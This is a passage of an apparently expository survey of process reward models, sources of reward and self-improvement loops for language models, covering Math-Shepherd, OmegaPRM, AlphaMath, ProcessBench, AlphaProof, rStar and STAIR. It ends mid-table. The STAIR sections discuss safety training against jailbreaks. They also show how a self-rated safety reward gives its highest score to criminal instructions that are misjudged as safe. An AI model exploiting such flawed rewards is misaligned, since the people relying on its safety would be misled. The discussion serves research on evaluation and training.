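A critic trained on noisy labels can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had Llama-2-70b, fine-tuned on MetaMath's data, write 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems. The majority vote was right on 39.4% of the problems, an ORM's choice on 40.4% and Math-Shepherd's choice on 44.5%. They also used a smaller version of the critic to train another model, Mistral-7B, by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the critic's choice among Mistral-7B's answers was right on 37.3% of MATH problems, compared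 with 35.1% for the majority vote. Afterwards, the critic's choice was right on 41.1% and the majority vote on 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the critic was no longer good enough for the improved model.

### Finding the first mistake faster

At eight rollouts per step, a solution with 16 steps needs 128 completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number with a method called OmegaPRM. A PRM can learn enough from the steps up to the first mistake, so the method only has to locate that mistake. It starts rollouts from the middle of a solution with a wrong result. If any of them succeeds, it searches the second half for the mistake, and otherwise the first. In one illustration, a quarter of the rollouts succeed after step 4, half after step 6 and none after step 7, which makes step 7 the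 first mistake. Four such tests, or 32 completions, are enough for a solution with 16 steps.

The shortcut makes each test matter more. If the true success rate after step 4 is 25%, there is a 10% chance that all eight rollouts fail, and the program then searches for a mistake among four correct steps.

OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and reuses them. It prioritizes wrong answers that started from a promising state, because these contain mistakes that the policy could have avoided. With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from testing every step. They trained on 1.5 million of the 15 million.

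In their abstract, Luo and colleagues attribute Gemini Pro's improvement from 51% to 69.4% on 500 MATH problems to this process supervision combined with weighted voting. Most of that gain comes from voting, since a plain majority vote over 64 answers reaches 67.2%. Weighting the votes by the critic's scores adds 2.2 points, about one standard error for a test of this size. With the smaller Gemma 2, the critic adds 3.5 points. Luo and colleagues also note that their method, unlike AlphaGo Zero, needs a known answer to every question.

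### Values read off the search tree

Monte Carlo labelling throws away a resource that a self-improvement loop already has, namely the averages in its search tree. Chen, Liao and colleagues, in *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, from the same 2024 conference as AlphaLLM, use these averages as labels. They add a small output layer to the policy, so that one network both writes steps and estimates values, as in AlphaGo Zero. A finished answer earns +1 if its result is right and −1 if it is wrong. When the search reaches an unfinished node, it uses the network's estimate instead of running rollouts. Each number travels back up the tree, and the average over all N visits that passed through a step becomes the training target for the text that ends with this step:

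Q(s, a) = (sum of the estimates and rewards from these visits) / N

If the network first rates a step at 0.1, and then three visits end in right answers and one in a wrong answer, Q is (0.1 + 3 − 1) / 5 = 0.42. On this scale a success rate p corresponds to 2p − 1, so 0.42 means a success rate of about 71%.

Training minimises

−log π(correct solution) + β · Σ (V(s) − Q)²

The first term makes correct solutions more probable. The sum, weighted by β, runs over the steps of both correct and wrong solutions, so wrong solutions improve the critic without serving as examples for the policy.

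Q differs somewhat from the value defined above. Selection visits steps with good scores more often, so the average reflects what the policy achieves with search, normally more than it achieves alone. When few visits reach a finished answer, Q also consists largely of the network's own earlier estimates.

Chen and colleagues ran three rounds on 15,000 questions with known results, starting from DeepSeekMath-Base-7B and letting it run Python code. Under greedy decoding, the model's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 73.5% on GSM8K and from 33.2% to 53.6% on MATH. As with AlphaLLM on GSM8K, the starting model had only been pretrained, which probably accounts for some of this gain. The gain is still large for a loop given no written solutions. By comparison, DeepSeekMath-Instruct, a model from the same family fine-tuned on 776,000 annotated examples, scores 57.4% on MATH. Unlike AlphaLLM, AlphaMath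 also retrains its critic in every round.

AlphaMath solves 64.0% of the MATH problems when it uses the critic in a tree search at test time, taking 10.1 seconds per problem. A simpler procedure, *step-level beam search*, solves 66.3% in 2.3 seconds per problem. It keeps three partial answers, samples five next steps for each, and retains the three results with the highest value estimates from the critic. Once the network has learned values from trees, building another tree at test time seems to add little.

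During testing there is no known result, so the critic has to score finished answers too. Most correct answers get scores near +1. The scores of wrong answers cluster near both −1 and +1, so the critic scores a good part of them as if they were correct.

### What the Qwen team learned about Monte Carlo labels

None of these accuracy figures shows whether a critic can tell a correct step from a wrong one. ProcessBench, a benchmark from late 2024, tests this directly. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes it, the benchmark contains solutions by various language models to problems from four collections of increasing difficulty: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A critic has to name the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. If e is its accuracy on solutions with a mistake and c its accuracy on correct ones, its score is

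F1 = 2ec / (e + c)

A critic that approves everything has e = 0 and therefore scores 0.

Alibaba's Qwen team used this test to compare sources of labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained otherwise similar critics with 7 billion parameters on rollout labels, on the verdicts of a larger language model and on PRM800K. They also let each critic choose among eight answers to problems from seven collections:

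| Source of labels | Solutions or samples | Accuracy, best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The critic trained on human labels detects mistakes far better than the others and uses the least training data, but it scores lower on best-of-8 than both critics trained on Qwen's data. The differences there are small, and a majority vote scores 66.2%, more than any of the four critics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that recognising right final answers and detecting wrong steps are different abilities and need separate tests.

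Rollout labels are weak mainly on hard problems. On GSM8K, the critic trained on Qwen's rollouts has an F1 of 74.0, above the 68.2 of the critic trained on human labels. On OlympiadBench, its F1 falls to 19.4, compared with 50.7 for the critic trained on human labels, and it reports a mistake in 59% of the entirely correct solutions. This would be expected if many correct steps in hard problems had no successful rollout among eight and were therefore labelled as mistakes. The critic trained on Math-Shepherd's data errs in the opposite direction. On OlympiadBench, it accepts 94% of the correct solutions but locates the mistake in only 7% of the faulty ones.

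As a remedy, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first mistake was. About 40% of the data survived, and a critic trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The critics they released, trained on data filtered this way, score 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

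The Qwen team also found that hard labels worked much better than soft ones after filtering. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference, and Luo and colleagues got higher accuracy on steps with soft labels (70.1%) than with hard ones (63.3%). Filtering may explain these conflicting results, since the Qwen team also saw little difference without it.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also argue that PRMs have shifted from judging steps to judging outcomes. On ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right result, Math-Shepherd's critic located the mistake in 14% of cases, the critic trained on human labels in 38%, and their own large critic in 58%. Four published critics gave their lowest step score to the final step, which normally states the result, in more than 40% of solutions. Since best-of-N with a PRM usually ranks solutions by the lowest step score or by the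 product of all scores, such a critic works much like an ORM. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this shift to tuning PRMs for best-of-N accuracy, which counts only final results.

Tuning may not be the whole explanation, because an accurate value estimate would show the same pattern. The model may recover from a mistake before it writes a result, but once it has written a wrong one, the value is 0. A critic trained on rollouts may have learned what its labels measure. Those labels also affect how to combine step scores. If the values along a correct solution are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, their product is 0.4, even though the solution succeeded. Consistent with this, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score works best for critics trained on rollouts, and the product or the minimum for those trained on the judgments of people or language models.

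### Critics that reason before they score

Most early PRMs read a step and output only a number. Since 2025, many critics have written an analysis of the step before giving a verdict. *R-PRM* (2025), an early example, was motivated by the shortage of good step labels and by the noise and heavy compute use of rollouts. Its 7-billion-parameter version reaches an F1 of 70.4 on ProcessBench.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a critic may not need step labels. In its method, TIPS, a language model writes out its reasoning about a solution, then labels every step, and finally judges the result. Reinforcement learning rewards the model only when that final judgment is correct. Trained on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench.

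The idea is that rewarding good verdicts also encourages careful checking, because checking the steps helps to get the verdict right. Fan and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps. The bound equals the initial uncertainty about the verdict, minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which steps were correct, minus a term that grows with the critic's error rate. It is weak when the verdict is easy to guess or when success depends little on the steps. It applies only to the reasoning, not to the step labels that follow, so the evidence for the labels is the test score.

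The written reasoning appears to be essential. Fan and colleagues trained two older kinds of critic, which output scores directly, from a closely related 4-billion-parameter model on the same 3,200 verdicts. These critics scored 26.7 and 28.6, while TIPS scored 77.7 with that model. But the model already scored 63.8 when prompted to check solutions, so TIPS mostly improved an ability it already had.

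In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also give the critic the steps that follow the one it is scoring and its own verdicts on earlier steps. Without the later steps, the F1 of the 4-billion-parameter version after its first training stage drops from 72.3 to 56.3. In a search, the later steps do not exist yet, so the system has to complete every candidate before the critic can score it. This raised accuracy in a guided search from 48.6% to 55.0% over six mathematics tests, but used 72% more tokens. It also makes the score of a step depend on the policy again, since the score is affected by the continuation that the policy happened to write.

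Recent results on ProcessBench, from Fan and colleagues and, for GPRM, from Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, are as follows:

| Critic | Source of training labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPRM, 14B | Stronger model and people | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| GenPRM, 32B | Rollouts and stronger model | 83.1 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Rollouts and judge | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
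| Claude 4.7 Opus, prompted | None | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Instruct, prompted | None | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4B | Correctness of results only | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | None | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, reasons at length before answering, which may be why it is still ahead of newer models here. GPRM's larger version scores 74.6 on PRMBench, a test with artificially inserted mistakes, and the 7-billion-parameter version of GenPRM scores 67.4.

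Critics do less well outside mathematics. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests them on the actions of agents that use tools, where a task may succeed despite a bad step or fail despite good ones. Fan and colleagues report that TIPS raised the same 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding the first mistake only from 43.7% to 49.1%. This fits their analysis, which predicts a smaller benefit where steps and outcomes are loosely connected.

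High scores on ProcessBench also do not carry over to harder mathematics. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians marked each step. A step counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake or relies on a claim without sufficient support. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 37.3 at finding the first mistake, less than half its result on ProcessBench, while GPT-5 scored 69.7. The weaker critics accepted nearly every step. These figures are from October 2025, before TIPS, GPRM and the current frontier models. Nearly four fifths of the solutions answer open-ended questions, most of which ask for a proof. Rollouts cannot supply training labels for these questions because a program has no known result to check the answers against.

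## Where the reward comes from

A known result can settle whether "15 euros" is right, but it cannot grade a proof, a computer program or a refusal to help with a crime. Rewards for language models come from six sources, listed here from the one that takes the most from outside the model to the one that takes the least:

| Source | Who supplies the verdict | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Where it applies |
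|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | A program that applies the rules of logic | Every step of the proof is valid | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended | Mathematics in a formal language |
| Execution and tests | A computer, with tests that people usually write | The program works on the tested inputs | All other inputs | Programming, calculation |
| Known final answers | People who solved the problems earlier | The result is right | The reasoning | Problems with one short result |
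| Critic trained on preferences | People who compared answers earlier | The answer resembles ones they preferred | Whatever they could not judge | Almost any text |
| Agreement | The model's other answers, or a second model | Several attempts reach the same result | Mistakes that the attempts share | Questions with comparable answers |
| Self-judgement | The model itself | The model rates the answer highly | Whether the rating is right | Any text |

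### Proof checking in AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's loop to formal proofs. AlphaProof works with Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. A user proves a statement in Lean by applying *tactics*, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. A small core program then verifies the complete proof.

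In AlphaProof's search, the state is the list of current assumptions and open goals, and each step is one tactic. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates the value of a state. Lean rejects invalid tactics at once. The search can exactly identify and merge tactics that lead to the same state, whereas AlphaLLM has to estimate from the wording whether two steps are equivalent.

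Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so the value of a state is minus the number of tactics the proof still needs. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all have to be proved, only the longest branch counts. If a split leaves one part that needs three tactics and another that needs seven, the total is −1 − 7 = −8, not −11. This rule favours splits into parts of similar difficulty. The search also gives priority to the part that looks hardest.

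People contributed a great deal before the loop started. The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 examples of tactics in Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. It also needed problems to prove, and few existed in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate problems into Lean. It turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, many for each problem. The translator's training began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated. To get more examples, Hubert and colleagues had AlphaProof try to prove that machine translations were equivalent to an expert's translation of the same problem, and kept the ones it proved equivalent.

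In each round of the loop, a scheduler picks a statement and randomly assigns the system to prove or disprove it. The search continues until it finds a proof or disproof that Lean accepts, or until its budget runs out. Successful attempts become training data, and failed ones are discarded. The network learns to predict the tactics that worked and the number of tactics still needed. The scheduler prioritises new problems and those the system solves only sometimes, and it allocates more search to problems after failures. This provides a natural curriculum, as self-play does for a Go program. Mistranslated statements do little harm, because a valid proof of an unintended theorem is still useful for training.

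Once trained, AlphaProof can spend more computation on a hard problem in two ways. It can search longer, or it can generate hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem and run the whole training loop on them. Hubert and colleagues tested both on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Computation is measured in time on one TPU, Google's processor for machine learning:

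| Computation per problem | Olympiad, % solved | Putnam, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes, search only | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 hours, search only | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 days, with training on variants | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 days, with training on variants | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Searching 360 times longer adds 10 to 12 percentage points. The main training helped more. The final network solves about 30% of the Olympiad problems with 300 search cycles, and earlier versions did not reach that level even with far more search.

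At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the five problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

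A proof checker can also be used without tree search. Hubert and colleagues compare AlphaProof with two provers published after the 2024 Olympiad, Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They describe both as language models that write explanations and formal proofs together, and mention no tree search in either. These provers solve 1.6% and 5.3% of the Putnam problems, far fewer than AlphaProof does in two minutes. On easier high-school competition problems they reach 80.7% and 88.9%, while AlphaProof reaches 96.3% on a corrected version of the same set. The gap cannot be attributed to tree search alone, because the systems also differ in training data and computation.

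### Tests and known answers

A computer can test a program by running it, without needing a proof. The survey by Wei and colleagues describes RethinkMCTS, which searches for programs and runs them on tests. When a program fails, the system turns the failure into written feedback and uses it to revise the reasoning step that went wrong. RethinkMCTS also combines the test results with the model's own assessment.

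Wei and colleagues note that searches that generate code usually pass the best result up the tree instead of the average. Suppose ten programs follow from one plan, and one passes every test and scores 1 while the rest score 0. The plan's average is 0.1 and its maximum is 1. Using the maximum makes sense because the user needs only one working program, but it also gives full credit to a plan whose only passing program has a bug the tests missed.

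A known final answer works like a test with a single case. Grading this way takes little work because the same answer can be used to check any number of attempts. AlphaLLM's 50 attempts at each training problem yielded about 375,000 right-or-wrong labels per collection. As with the notebooks, though, this check misses any mistake that does not change the result.

### Critics trained on preferences

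Where there is no right answer, people can still say which of two answers they prefer. The usual way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and assumes

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the critic to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A one-point lead for answer A over answer B then corresponds to people choosing A 73% of the time, and a two-point lead to 88%. Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes none of these probabilities. This is a problem for self-improvement loops like AlphaLLM's, which keep answers that score above a fixed threshold, because preferences alone do not determine which scores are good enough.

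Human judgements enter once, before the loop, and the critic extends them to new answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that such labels are expensive and may be of little use where models already outperform people. Not all preference data comes from people. UltraFeedback, a widely used collection, contains ratings by AI.

In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well labelled preferences work for safety training. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 examples, half about safety and half about helpfulness, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without training a separate critic. The model's score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to *jailbreaks* (prompts that disguise a harmful request), rose from 0.41 to 0.51, where 1 is best. But it became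 less helpful, and its win rate against GPT-4's answers fell from 25.6% to 15.3%.

### Agreement between models in rStar

If several attempts at a problem reach the same result, that result is more likely to be right, and checking for agreement requires no labels. *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (Qi, Ma et al., 2024) introduces a system called rStar that uses this idea in two places.

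The first use of agreement among the model's samples is as the reward in the tree search. During the search, the model can write the next step, finish the solution, ask and answer a sub-question, answer a sub-question again, or rephrase the problem. When a branch reaches a result, its reward is the share of the model's samples that agree with that result, and the search passes this number back up the tree.

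rStar also uses agreement to choose among finished solutions. It cuts each solution at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through, and a second model completes it without seeing the rest. If both reach the same answer, the solution remains a candidate. In one example, the task is to find the product abc given a + b = 8, b + c = −3 and a + c = −5. The original solution correctly derives b = 5 and gets −120. One completion by the second model also gets −120, while another makes a mistake and gets −30. The completion that agrees contains a false equation, a + (−3 − b) = 8 − 3, whose left side actually equals −5, so the agreement confirmed the answer but not the reasoning behind it.

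rStar does not train any model, so its results show what agreement contributes to search and selection. On GSM8K, the accuracy of LLaMA2-7B rose from 12.5% for a single answer to 63.9%, with about 167 model calls per question. The tree search with a majority vote reached only 27.2%, so the second model accounts for 36.7 points of the gain.

Qi and colleagues describe the second model as having similar capability, but that hardly fits the one used here, Microsoft's Phi3-mini, which is smaller than LLaMA2-7B but solves 83.5% of GSM8K by itself. Using Phi3-mini alone would have given better results. Most of LLaMA2-7B's improvement therefore probably comes from the second model's knowledge of mathematics.

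A further experiment separates agreement from outside knowledge. Qi and colleagues kept LLaMA3-8B-Instruct as the model that searches and changed only the model that completes the solutions:

| Model completing the solutions | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 88.70 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct itself | 88.78 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct | 89.52 |
| Phi3-mini | 91.13 |
| GPT-4 | 92.57 |

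Using the same model as the checker solves only one more problem out of 1,319. Phi3-mini gains similarly little from checking itself, rising from 90.44% to 90.67% on GSM8K and not improving on a harder version of GSM8K. Two copies of a model make most of the same mistakes, and the majority vote has already used the information in their agreement. A different model can help even when it is not much stronger, because it makes different mistakes. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct scores 91.1% with Phi3-mini as its checker, slightly more than Phi3-mini scores when it checks itself using the same search.

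Rewarding agreement can also reinforce wrong answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require common knowledge, Phi3-mini's accuracy was 64.3% with a vote over 8 answers and 59.5% with a vote over 128. If a model usually gets a question wrong, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. A model trained repeatedly on such votes can become steadily more confident in its errors.

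### Self-scoring in MCT Self-Refine

The last source of reward is the model's own scoring of its answers. *Accessing GPT-4 level Mathematical Olympiad Solutions via Monte Carlo Tree Self-refine* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses these scores in a search where every node is a complete answer and every branch is a revision. The search starts with a first attempt or a dummy answer such as "I don't know." The model criticises an answer, uses the criticism to rewrite it, and scores the new version between −100 and +100.

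Models tend to give all their answers similarly high scores. To counteract this, the prompt tells the model to be harsh and never to give full marks, and the program lowers any score above 95. The model also scores each answer several times. The quality of an answer is then

Q = ½ · (lowest score + average score)

If an answer receives scores of 80, 60 and 40, its average score is 60 and its quality is 50, halfway between the average and the lowest score. Including the lowest score penalises answers that the model scores inconsistently. When an answer has revisions, the search replaces its quality with the average of its own quality and that of its best revision. If the best revision has a quality of 90, the answer's quality rises from 50 to 70, because it proved a good starting point for revision.

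With Llama-3-8B and eight rounds of revision, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 96.7% on GSM8K and from 24.4% to 58.2% on MATH. These results would be remarkable if the reward used no outside information, but the paper does not make clear how the search picks its final answer. It takes the best one "according to Q values or other conditions." If those conditions included the known correct answer, or if a problem counted as solved whenever any version was right, the figures would show that the model can eventually produce a correct answer, but not that it can tell which of its answers is correct.

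Experiments by Qi and colleagues give grounds for this suspicion. When they had LLaMA3-8B-Instruct verify its own solutions, accuracy on GSM8K was 86.6%, compared with 88.7% for a majority vote. Even when GPT-4 completed the solutions, accuracy was 92.6%, well below the 96.7% that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report for a similar model without help.

Qi and colleagues also examined self-scoring in RAP, an earlier tree search that breaks a problem into sub-questions. RAP multiplies two scores: the model's rating of how useful a sub-question is, and the agreement among its answers to that sub-question. Replacing the usefulness rating with random numbers lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K only from 56.3% to 55.5%, so the rating contained almost no useful information. Replacing the agreement score, which did contain useful information, lowered accuracy to 49.7%. But Qi and colleagues tested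 small models from 2023, and newer models of similar size, such as the critics in the preceding section, can check solutions far better.

### Judging safety with STAIR

Safety is an aim for which no checker exists, and STAIR tries to do better than labelled preferences by adding reasoning, tree search and self-judgement. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues first had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 20,000 prompts as titled reasoning steps that end in a final answer. They fine-tuned the model on these, so that it would consider the risks of a request before responding. The model then searches over its own reasoning steps. It rates each final answer for helpfulness H and safety S, both between −1 and 1, and the reward is

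R = S · H + 2S = S · (H + 2)

Because H + 2 is always positive, R has the same sign as S, so every answer rated safe scores higher than every answer rated unsafe. Greater helpfulness raises the score of a safe answer but lowers that of an unsafe one, since detailed help with a crime is worse than vague help. A useful and harmless answer with S = 0.9 and H = 0.8 gets 2.52. A plain refusal with S = 0.9 and H = −0.5 gets 1.35. Detailed instructions for a crime, with S = −0.8 and H = 0.9, get −2.32.

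Zhang, Zhang and colleagues derive this formula from the properties they want it to have, but it cannot correct a wrong rating. If the model fails to recognise that the instructions are criminal and rates their safety at 0.9, they get 2.61, the highest reward of all. The term meant to lower the reward for detailed harmful answers then raises it.

The search yields pairs of better and worse steps, on which the model trains before the next round. After three rounds, both models that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested resisted jailbreaks much better:

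| Score on StrongReject | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| After training on GPT-4o's rewrites | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| After round 1 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| After round 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| After round 3 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

About half of Llama's total gain and three quarters of Qwen's came before the first search, from examples that a stronger model had written. The rest came from the loop, which did not reduce helpfulness. Llama's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 31.2% to 38.7% during the three rounds.

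The largest gains came in rounds 2 and 3, when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added jailbreak prompts to the training set. But Llama reached only 0.73 when the researchers used all the prompts in a single round, so repeating the cycle with an improved model evidently helped too. Because StrongReject is an outside test, these gains are better evidence for self-judgement than a rise in the model's own ratings would be.

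Self-judgement may work here partly because judging is easier than responding. A jailbreak hides the harmful purpose of a request, but harmful instructions are often easy to recognise once they are written out. The model can therefore rate the finished answer even if it did not recognise the request as harmful.

### What "self" means in self-improvement

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues state that their loop needs no external signals beyond prompts, and AlphaLLM's abstract promises improvement "without additional annotations." Both claims are true of a particular stage. It is more informative to ask what enters each system, and when:

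| System | From outside, before the loop | From outside, during the loop |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The rules of Go | The result of every game under those rules |
| AlphaProof | Human proofs, expert translations, a million problems | Lean's verdict on every attempt |
| AlphaMath | 15,000 questions | The known answer to each question, in every round |
| AlphaLLM | About 7,500 known answers per collection | Rollouts by a separate mathematics model; on MATH, a calculation tool |
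| STAIR | 20,000 answers rewritten by GPT-4o | New prompts |

The word "self" is accurate for all five systems in the sense that the policy produces its own training examples. Only STAIR also uses the policy to evaluate them.

AlphaLLM lies between STAIR and the systems that receive an outside verdict in every round, because known answers influence its policy only through fixed critics. Tian and colleagues state in their results section that they use final-answer annotations.

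Learning from a fixed set of outside judgements is different from learning with no outside feedback or with constant outside feedback. A claim that a model "improved itself" could describe any of these cases. The difference matters most for how long the model can keep improving, because a fixed set of judgements may run out of useful corrections, while a checker can judge new attempts indefinitely.

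### The gap between judging and generating

A self-improvement loop without an external reward signal can still work if the model judges answers better than it writes them. This is plausible because many problems are easier to check than to solve. For example, finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

Song and colleagues turn this intuition into a quantity they call the *generation–verification gap*. Let J be the average true quality of a model's answers. A judge accepts some of the answers and rejects the others. The gap is

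gap = J(accepted answers) − J(all answers)

Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right, and when it judges them, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 32/50 = 64%, so the gap between this and the model's original accuracy is 24 points. If training reproduces the accepted answers faithfully, the next model will be right 64% of the time. In general, the improvement is at least the gap minus whatever is lost in training.

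The gap therefore depends on whether a model accepts its right answers more often than its wrong ones, which "judging better than generating" describes only loosely. A model that solves 90% of problems has no gap if it accepts everything it writes, while a model that solves 10% can have one. The answers must also vary in quality, since selecting among answers that are all right or all wrong cannot raise accuracy.

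Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families that had only been pretrained. Each model wrote 128 answers to each problem from GSM8K and MATH, then judged its own answers. The smallest models, including Llama-2-7B, had a gap of zero or below with nearly every judging method, although they solved some of the problems. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that LLaMA2-7B's judgments were almost random.

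The gap also depended on how the models judged answers. All the medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasoning before scoring, but even some with 14 or 32 billion parameters showed no gap when they only labeled an answer correct or incorrect. The *relative gap*, which divides the improvement by the room left for improvement, also grew with the computation used for pretraining. In the example above, the relative gap is 24/60, or 0.4.

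Song and colleagues then let one model judge another's answers. The gap grew with the judge's ability and shrank with the ability of the model that wrote the answers. This explains why, in rStar, a strong second model helps LLaMA2-7B greatly while Phi3-mini hardly benefits from judging itself.

Repeating the cycle of judging and training reduced the gap to about zero within a few rounds, whatever the size of the model. The example suggests why. If the judge made its errors at random, a second round would raise accuracy from 64% to 83% and a third to 93%. But a judge that shares the model's systematic errors tends to accept the same wrong answers every time. After one round of training, the model writes only answers that the judge accepts, so further rounds leave accuracy at 64%. The answers also became less diverse over the rounds, which leaves any judge less to choose from.

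### Whether a model can learn what it already holds

A more fundamental objection to self-judgement rests on the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A model's answers and its judgements of them both come from the model, so training on them cannot give it any information about the world that it did not already contain.

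Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the theorem but argue that self-improvement can still be useful, because a model may contain knowledge that it cannot easily use. Self-improvement makes this knowledge accessible, which is a computational gain that adds no information. They call the process *sharpening* because it concentrates the model's probability on the answers that the model itself rates highest.

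The simplest example rates an answer by the probability the model gives to the whole answer. Suppose a model starts with method A with probability 0.6 and method B with probability 0.4. The most likely ending has a probability of 0.2 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces an answer with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The most likely complete answer uses B and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding misses it by choosing one token at a time, even though the model's own probabilities already make it the more likely answer.

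Finding a model's most likely answer can be extremely hard when answers are long, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. A practical compromise is to sample many answers and keep the most likely one. Huang and colleagues tried this with 50 samples per question on six tasks with seven models, and it often beat greedy decoding. In some of these cases, they also fine-tuned the model on the selected answers, and it kept much of the benefit when generating only one answer per question.

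The theory also shows that sharpening can fail when the model rarely produces a good answer. An answer that the model writes once in a thousand attempts on average has only a 63% chance of appearing among a thousand samples. Huang and colleagues prove that simple sampling methods cannot avoid this limit in the worst case, though reinforcement learning that explores unusual answers can sometimes do so. Sharpening also depends on the model's most confident answers tending to be right. When they are wrong, it makes the errors more probable.

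How much the objection matters depends on the kind of knowledge. A model cannot work out the date of an event it never read about, and Song and colleagues found that most models did not improve themselves on questions that require looking up information. *The Future of Facts* (2026) revisits the gap for factual questions. Mathematics is different because its results follow from premises the model may already have. Similarly, the rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to find good moves.

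The comparison with Go supports self-improvement in general better than it supports self-judgement. AlphaGo Zero learned from games scored by the rules of Go, so its misconceptions could not affect the scoring. A model that judges itself might still acquire new abilities, for example if practice on easy problems helped with harder ones. Song and colleagues consider this possible but did not observe it. When training improved a model more than the generation-verification gap predicted, the model had only learned the required answer format. AlphaProof, which used Lean to check every attempt, solved a growing number of problems it had not trained on throughout its main training run.

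## Turning search results into a better model

AlphaLLM trains on one trajectory from each search tree and discards the rest, which contains wrong answers, alternative steps from the same point, and estimates of how promising each partial answer was. Other systems also train on this material and differ mainly in which parts they use.

### Training examples from one small tree

A jacket costs 80 euros. The shop takes 25% off, and a voucher takes off another 10 euros. To work out what the customer pays, a model tries two first steps and completes each of them in two ways:

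| First step | Second step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: 25% of 80 is 20, so the sale price is 60 euros. | A1: The voucher takes off 10 euros, which leaves 50. | Right |
| A (the same) | A2: Another 10% off 60 euros leaves 54. | Wrong |
| B: The discounts add up to 35%. | B1: 35% of 80 is 28, which leaves 52 euros. | Wrong |
| B (the same) | B2: 80 − 35 leaves 45 euros. | Wrong |

If a right result earns 1 and a wrong one 0, A has a value of 0.5, B has a value of 0, and the problem itself, at the root, has a value of 0.25. The training methods take different examples from this tree:

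| Training method | Examples |
|---|---|
| Imitating the best answer | A followed by A1 |
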